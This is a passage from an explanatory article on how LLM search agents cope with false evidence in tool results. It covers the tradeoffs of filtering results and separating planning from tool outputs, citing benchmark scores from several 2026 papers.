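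Let *A* be the agent's score with true evidence, *B* its score with false evidence, and *F* its score with none. Rejecting false evidence gains *F* − *B*, while rejecting true evidence loses *A* − *F*. In the earlier HotpotQA scores, the gain is 17.6 points and the loss 22.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, while for Llama-3.1-8B the gain is 2.8 and the loss 36.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because each run used only true evidence, only false evidence or none. They still show why the same filter could help one model and harm the other.

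After the filter rejected a result, the agent stayed in the search loop. Letting the agent leave the loop and reason freely could be a better fallback, especially for models that handle tool calls poorly, as Llama-3.1-8B seemed to.

### Separating planning from tool results

To stop errors from carrying over, developers can limit how much of an agent's history it reads at each step. One approach is to plan before calling any tools. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that write a structured plan and then carry it out, instead of reconsidering after every result. A false result then has fewer chances to change the plan. LLMCompiler, for example, works out which calls depend on one another and runs independent ones in parallel, which can save time. But a fixed plan also can't respond to useful but unexpected results, so some systems revise it as results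 arrive.

Planning first does not by itself protect an agent from false evidence. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short plan before entering the usual search loop. Planning raised its HotpotQA score with true evidence from 44.8 to 47.8 but lowered its score with shuffled evidence from 4.7 to 0.2. The plan and the search results shared one context, so the experiment did not test keeping them fully separate.

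*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared GPT-4o agents that kept everything in one context with agents that planned and ran tools in separate contexts. The separation was meant to keep raw tool outputs, repeated attempts and error logs from obscuring the reasoning. With 6 to 25 distractors present, the single-context agents scored higher for giving tools the right inputs (8.08 against 7.12) and for recognising which steps depended on others (5.95 against 5.67). The separated agents slowed down less under the distractors, with response time growing by a factor of 1.38, compared with 3.24 for the single-context agents.

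Separation may reduce accuracy because details get lost when one part of the system passes information to another. Dividing the work by subtask might lose fewer details. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to a single growing history that mixes information from different subtasks. The paper tests a method that separates the subtasks and reports better results with far fewer tokens on travel planning, simulated science experiments and HotpotQA.

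A planner that reads only summaries also has less chance to notice errors in them. Yang and colleagues' agents faced a similar problem when they relied on a sub-agent's short reports. Including the relevant source passage with each summary would let the planner check the summary against it, but the longer context could also contain more distractors.
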